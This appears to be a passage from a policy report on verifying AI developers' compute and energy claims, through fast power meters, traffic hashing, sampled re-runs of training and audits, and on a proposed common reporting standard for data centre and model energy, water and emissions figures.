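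They simulated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind and set the program to raise a false alarm on 1% of the inference recordings. When the operator did not try to disguise the training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them, and all of them when the rhythm drifted only moderately. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of the runs with no drift and 23% with moderate drift.

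The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The smart meters at most American businesses record use every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall, so someone would have to install a faster meter on the site's supply cable. That meter could stay outside the operator's control and would reveal nothing about the model or its data.

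With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's readings into one decision, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The study's main weakness is that nobody has tried the program on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The program also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and a similar rhythm could come from processing a large batch of inference jobs in step or from the power management built into the chips.

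The method can't show how large a run is, so it couldn't verify a FLOP figure. It would be more useful for claims about timing, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, because fast meters at all the company's sites might show when a dominant run began. Any other large training job that the company was free to continue would make the meter data harder to interpret.

### Recording network traffic and repeating work

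*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using the data that enters and leaves a site to check what the site did. Equipment on every outside connection would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the traffic that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data.

Later the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data fits the hashes and that the declared work produces those results. The inspector would never see customers' messages or the developer's code.

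Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic the site handles.

Cankaya and colleagues have a design but have not built a device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The design focuses on sites that answer customers' requests. It doesn't record traffic between chips inside the cluster, so it would not stop undeclared work, but it is meant to stop the results from leaving. It also requires physical monitoring of the building, and it doesn't solve the separate problem of reproducing an AI model's output exactly.

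Sampling could test a training log more directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes re-running random segments of training to see whether they give approximately the claimed results. If a tenth of the example run's log were false, repeating 30 randomly chosen hours would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Those hours are only 1.4% of the run, but repeating them would occupy 1,000 accelerators for 25 days.

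### Who would do the checking

Regulators can already make some of these comparisons, as the AI Office can with the entries on the EU's documentation form. Erben and colleagues say some checks need almost no effort beyond enforcing existing duties.

Electricity bills are harder for the AI Office to use, because the EU's data centre database doesn't name the operators' customers and some of its data may be unreliable. The AI Office would have to ask the developer which sites it used and then obtain the meter readings for those sites. Regular visits to count chips are still a proposal. At the example site, inspectors would expect to find 2,500 servers with eight accelerators each.

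Electricity companies could supply evidence that neither the developer nor the data centre operator controls. They already compare readings from meters along their lines with those from customers' meters to find stolen power. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, used this method against illegal cannabis farms that each drew an estimated 20 to 40 kW, and cut annual theft by more than 80%. However, utilities do this to protect their income, and they cannot learn from it what a customer's computers are doing.

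Cloud companies are the most promising second source for compute itself, because their invoices record accelerator-hours. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators obtain this information, but the AI Act requires the model's provider, not the cloud company, to document training compute. A cloud company may also be a close partner of the developer, which makes it a less independent source. For developers that own their chips, the chip seller's records would have to replace the invoices. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. No government yet does this for AI chips as a whole.

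Independent auditors could examine records that are too sensitive to send to several agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access to compute allocation, training processes and staff, and defines four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, so they could probably confirm that a FLOP total follows from the logs but not that the logs are complete. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have deeper access and rely less on the company's word.

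At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, which is consistent with current research on power meters and network records.

Audits so far depend largely on the company's consent, as METR's review of Anthropic did, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require yearly audits, is not yet law. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a paying client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

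## What would a common reporting standard contain?

Officials can compare a developer's logs with a data centre's meter readings only if both companies count the same things. Data centre operators already share definitions for measuring buildings, and large companies share rules for counting emissions, but AI models have no equivalent. More than a dozen working groups claim to be developing standards for AI emissions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, but none of these standards is in wide use.

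### What existing standards measure

| Standard | What it measures | Training | Inference | Building | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30134 | Ratios for a data centre, such as PUE and WUE | No | No | Yes | International standard, first parts published in 2016 |
| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI | Carbon emissions per unit of work | Yes | Yes | No separate figure | Ratified by an industry group in 2025 |
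| Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol | Emissions of a whole company | Within the total | Within the total | Within the total | In use, electricity rules under revision |
| AI Energy Score | Energy a model uses on set tasks | No | Yes | No | Voluntary public benchmark |

The ISO/IEC 30134 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), lets operators measure computing energy for PUE at the UPS, at the units that distribute power to the racks, or at the servers, as long as they state which. Stating the measurement point would explain why the same site can have a PUE of 1.23 or 1.27. The series also has an indicator for how busy the servers are, but it uses the average utilization of central processors, so it is of little use for a site full of accelerators.

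The Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, extended an existing ISO standard for software to AI. The formula is:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the number of units of work. Suppose a model uses 0.48 kWh to process a million tokens on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, and making the hardware adds 17 grams. The score is 209 grams per million tokens. It would be 37 grams on the French grid, which emits 41 grams per kWh, although the model is no more efficient. A standard should therefore have developers report E separately.

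The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* calls for two scores from each provider, one for development and training and one for inference and monitoring. The unit of work can be tokens, inferences or FLOP, so two compliant companies could publish scores that can't be compared. According to the foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, submission to ISO was scheduled for the second quarter of 2026. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, published in August, mentions the ratification but no ISO approval.

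The GHG Protocol is one of the most widely used sets of rules for reporting company emissions. It divides emissions into scope 1, from fuel the company burns; scope 2, from electricity it buys; and scope 3, from elsewhere in its supply chain. Since 2015 it has required companies to report scope 2 emissions by both the location-based and the market-based method.

A proposed revision would make large companies match renewable certificates to their electricity use hour by hour and count only clean power that the grid could plausibly deliver to them. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses and low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. Some critics feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters argued that only matched purchases finance new clean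 generation where and when it is needed.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board asked for more work on several market-based methods. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) expected a second consultation later in the year and a final standard in 2027, but the protocol's chief executive declined to give Trellis, a sustainability news site, a timeline. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that major energy users will still have to disclose how closely they match each hour. AI developers could adopt the same compromise, since publishing an hourly figure doesn't commit a company to any particular way of counting certificates.

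The AI Energy Score, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, measures models' energy use under identical conditions. It processes one request at a time and leaves out cooling, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how much energy a large service uses.

### What researchers would ask for

Morand and colleagues propose a table of eight facts about each final training run: its duration, the type and number of chips, the server configuration, the utilization, the type of data centre, its PUE, and the country or state. With these, other people can redo the calculation. Their own estimate for BLOOM, an open model, shows why the location is needed. They estimated 220 tonnes of emissions, against published figures of 50 to 80 tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed where it was trained and on what electricity.

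The table leaves out experiments, inference and water. Morrison and colleagues would add the energy used in every training stage, the cooling type, the mix of power sources, water usage effectiveness (WUE) and, at minimum, a multiplier for development. For their Olmo 3 models, the multiplier would be 4.6. A multiplier is easy to report, but a company that uses the same research for several models would first have to decide how to divide it among them.

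*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lists what customers need, in order of priority. Its lead author works at Watershed, a carbon-accounting company whose clients would benefit from the data. The essential entries are the model family, the energy per 1,000 tokens, the emissions per million tokens by both methods, and the region that handles the requests. Energy per token is the developer's total energy divided by its total tokens, which is a mean and so avoids the problem of published medians.

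Even so, the number depends on the mix of tokens, because output tokens take about three times as much energy as input tokens. The list's sample entries are 0.40 Wh per 1,000 input tokens, 1.20 Wh for output and 0.48 Wh for the two blended. The blended figure is correct only if nine tokens in ten are input, so developers should report input and output separately. Long prompts also raise the energy per token, so a single average will understate the energy used by agents that read long documents.

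The list would require providers to update each figure within two quarters. If energy use per prompt fell as fast as Google's did, 33-fold in a year, a six-month-old figure would be nearly six times too high.

Training emissions per token are a weaker metric because they depend on how many tokens a model handles in its lifetime, which developers cannot know in advance. The white paper's default of 0.1 kg per million tokens assumes 10,000 tonnes of training emissions and 10¹⁴ lifetime tokens. With a tenth as many tokens, the figure would be 1 kg. Developers should therefore report total training emissions and let others calculate the per-token figure.

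*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) proposes compulsory disclosure thresholds of 10²³ FLOP for training and 10 million queries a day for services. Services above the threshold would report their electricity use, emissions and PUE every quarter. The training threshold would cover many modest models, although Bahi and colleagues say it targets the largest runs. At the efficiency of the example run, 10²³ FLOP takes only about 59 MWh, or $4,700 of electricity at $80 per MWh.

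The query threshold doesn't account for how much energy each query uses. At 0.24 Wh each, 10 million queries a day need an average of 100 kW, a fifth of the 500 kW at which an EU data centre must report. If each query started an agent that used 12 Wh, the same number would need 5 MW. A threshold in energy, such as 1,100 MWh a quarter (a constant 500 kW), would reflect this difference.

Bahi and colleagues also combine nine indicators into one weighted score, which they have not yet applied to a deployed system. Energy per token enters the score three times, once directly and again through the carbon and water indicators calculated from it. The underlying figures would be more useful than the score, and Bahi and colleagues recommend publishing those too.

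### A combined schedule

The schedule below combines these templates with rules in force or proposed by governments. Fields, or parts of fields, marked "new" do not appear in that form in any of these sources. Most of the division between public and confidential figures is also new. Auditors would see everything the regulator sees, plus the logs, invoices and meter readings behind it.

Data centre operators would report on each site with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, the EU's threshold:

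| Field and unit | System boundary | Period | Public sees | Regulator sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, owner, operator | Each building, with a shared code for its campus | Before approval, then when it changes | All, except defence sites | All | EU form; campus code and timing new |
| Installed IT power, MW | Rated power of all computing equipment, no cooling | Year | Exact figure | Exact figure | EU form |
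| Total energy, MWh | Electricity and fuel entering the site, plus on-site solar and wind | Year | Yearly total | Monthly totals | EU form; monthly totals new |
| Computing energy, MWh | Measured at the racks | Year | Exact figure, unless the operator proves a specific harm | Exact figure | EU form and draft label |
| On-site generation, MWh by source | All generators serving the site, whoever owns them | Year | Exact figure | Exact figure | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* |
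| Water, cubic metres | Intake and evaporation separately, without power stations | Year | Exact figures | Exact figures | EU form; evaporation new |
| Emissions, tonnes of CO₂e | Electricity by both methods, on-site fuel separately | Year | Exact figures | Exact figures | GHG Protocol |
| Computing energy by customer, MWh | Every customer averaging at least 500 kW | Quarter | Nothing | Exact figures | New |

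Developers would report on each model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Field and unit | System boundary | Period | Public sees | Regulator sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run, FLOP and start date | Every run expected to take the model past the threshold | Six months ahead | Nothing | All | US proposal of 2024; start date new |
| Training compute, FLOP | The EU's cumulative count, with abandoned runs and teacher models listed separately | Before training, at release, after updates | Total, to one significant figure, at release | Every item, to two significant figures | EU form; Casper and colleagues |
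| Training energy, MWh | Whole data centre, for the same steps as the compute | At release | Total | Each stage | EU form; Morrison and colleagues |
| Development compute, accelerator-hours | Experiments and failed runs | At release | Multiple of the final runs | Hours | Morrison and colleagues |
| Chip type, number of chips, days, utilization | The runs counted above | At release | Chip type | All | Morand and colleagues |
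| Training location | The runs counted above | At release | Country or state | Each site | Morand and colleagues; site new |
| Inference energy, Wh per 1,000 input and output tokens | Whole data centre, including idle machines | Quarter | Each model and region | The same, with token totals | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*; token totals new |

The same developers would also report on the company as a whole:

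| Field and unit | System boundary | Period | Public sees | Regulator sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, accelerators by type and FLOP/s at 16 bits | All chips the developer can use, owned or rented, and its largest linked cluster | Quarter | Nothing | All | 2023 executive order; rented chips new |
| Compute allocation, accelerator-hours | Training, experiments, internal inference, customers and safety work, with AI-directed jobs marked | Quarter, and within four business days of a large change | Industry totals | All | Chan and colleagues; ARI |
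| Inference energy, MWh | All services together, above 1,100 MWh | Quarter | Total | Each model | Bahi and colleagues; threshold new |
| Suppliers | Every site and cloud company used | Quarter | Nothing | All | New |

Each entry should name the version of the method behind it, so that readers don't mistake a new definition for a real change.

### If the developer rents its compute

If the developer of the example run rents its accelerators from a cloud company that keeps them in another company's building, no single company has all the figures.

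| Figure | Value | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer |
| Accelerator-hours | 43.2 million | Developer and cloud company |
| Computing energy | 60,500 MWh | Cloud company, from sensors in the servers, or building operator, from its meters |
| PUE | 1.2 | Building operator |
| Water | 30 million litres | Building operator |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 400 g per kWh | Electricity company or a public database |
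| Renewable certificates | Depends on the contract | Whichever company bought them |

The developer can complete its report only if its suppliers pass on energy, PUE and water figures. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 models on a cluster in Texas hosted by Cirrascale, and got the efficiency figures from Cirrascale and its electricity company, Austin Energy. Some organisations don't get such figures. The Green Software Foundation describes one that knew how much data moved through its system but not how much power the rented hardware drew.

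The standard should therefore require suppliers to send these figures with the monthly bill. Bahi and colleagues want cloud companies to automatically report the energy use and emissions of each customer's jobs, first voluntarily and later by law. Amazon and Microsoft already give customers emissions data by service, but their published methods do not list their AI model services separately. If the law also required suppliers to report, the EU's documentation form would no longer need the "N/A" option for energy.

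Inference needs a different rule because when customers use a model through a cloud company's own service, that company sees the traffic and the developer may see none of it. Whoever runs the model should report the tokens it processes and the energy it uses, under a code that identifies the model.

### Counting everything once

Suppose the site in this example uses 300,000 MWh in the year. The operator reports that total, and the developer reports 72,600 MWh for training. Adding the two reports would count the training energy twice and give 372,600 MWh. National totals should therefore come only from operators' reports, and developers' reports should show where part of that energy went. If the site's other customers used 200,000 MWh, the operator has 27,400 MWh left to explain, for example as idle servers.

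Cooling can also be counted twice. If the cloud company's figure of 72,600 MWh already includes cooling and the developer multiplies it by the PUE, the result is 87,100 MWh. Whenever one company gives another an energy figure, it should state whether the figure includes cooling.

When a chip's owner and the developer using it both report it, officials can take the total number of chips from owners' reports and use developers' reports only to see who controls them. When several developers share a cluster, accelerator-hours work better than chip counts. Two companies that each use the example cluster half the time would each report 21.6 million accelerator-hours instead of 20,000 chips.

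Renewable certificates can lead to the same clean power being counted twice. Suppose a grid supplies 100 GWh, of which 40 GWh is wind power and 60 GWh comes from gas at 400 grams per kWh. A data centre that uses 40 GWh buys certificates for all the wind power and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the grid average of 240 grams to their 60 GWh, they report 14,400 tonnes, although the gas plants emitted 24,000. The GHG Protocol addresses this with the residual mix, the average emission rate of electricity that nobody has claimed. Here that is 400 grams, so the other customers report the full 24,000 tonnes.

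A cloud company could also assign its certificates selectively. If it uses 10 TWh, has certificates for 5 TWh and runs AI services that use 2 TWh, it could assign 2 TWh of certificates to those services and describe them as fully renewable. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes sharing certificates among services in proportion to their electricity use, which would make the AI services 50% renewable.

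The paper also suggests a rule for distillation, borrowed from the accounting for recycled aluminium. The new model's footprint includes the energy the teacher used to generate training data, but not the energy used to train the teacher. This rule avoids double-counting emissions but would not suit safety thresholds, which should reflect the abilities a model inherits from its teacher.

### The burden on small developers

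Large developers can afford the reporting work, which the 2024 American proposal estimated at about 330 hours a year per company. But a student who spends 500 GPU-hours adapting an open model uses about 840 kWh, which costs $67 at $80 per MWh, so filling in a long form could cost more than the electricity.

*Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short voluntary record that developers of open models would add to the page where they publish the model. The record would list the hardware, training time, estimation method, water use, grid or region, and the model from which the new one derives. Software would fill in much of it. Small teams could use regional averages or mark an entry as unavailable.

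Raza and colleagues argue that adapted models matter because there are so many of them. They estimate that adaptations of Llama 3 used between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But they cite only 146 documented adaptations, at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each. Even at 500 hours each, these total 73,000 GPU-hours, about 1% of the original training. Reaching half would take 7,700 adaptations of that size. There may be thousands of undocumented ones, but the evidence so far doesn't justify requiring reports from everyone who adapts a model.

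Tiered requirements would fit these numbers better. Developers would complete the full schedule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU already requires them to notify the Commission. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, they would supply only a short record with the eight facts that Morand and colleagues list, plus total compute and energy. Below 10²³ FLOP, the short record would remain voluntary.

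### Who could adopt it

The European Commission is the best candidate to go first because it already regulates both data centres and AI models, and it can prescribe how developers measure a model's energy use. But the EU would have to change its rules to collect location and water figures for models, or to let officials publish figures for individual sites.

**ISO and IEC** could define the energy and water measurements, since many operators already use their definition of PUE. They could add an indicator for accelerators and rules for counting tokens. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and committees often need years to agree. Bahi and colleagues want governments to require disclosure in 2026–2027 but expect common methods for life-cycle and water accounting only in 2028–2029. On that schedule, early reports would be hard to compare unless they included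 the raw quantities needed to recalculate the results later.

Emissions rules belong in the GHG Protocol, but there is no reason for it to define training compute or internal inference. Agreement can also be slow, as with the protocol's electricity revision, which began in 2022 and will last until at least 2027.

In the United States, the EIA could align its proposed survey with the EU form before the comment period closes on 26 January 2027. The most useful changes would be to collect figures for each building separately and to specify where operators measure computing energy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, could write rules for counting FLOP and categorizing jobs, though no federal law yet requires developers to use such rules.

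Commercial interests will slow all of these bodies. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses to the GHG Protocol's consultation, while campaign groups and academics sent 13%. Standards bodies need companies' advice because companies know the most about their own systems, but companies also gain from definitions that make their figures look small. Regulators could reduce companies' influence by testing each draft definition on the same few training runs and publishing how much it changes the totals.
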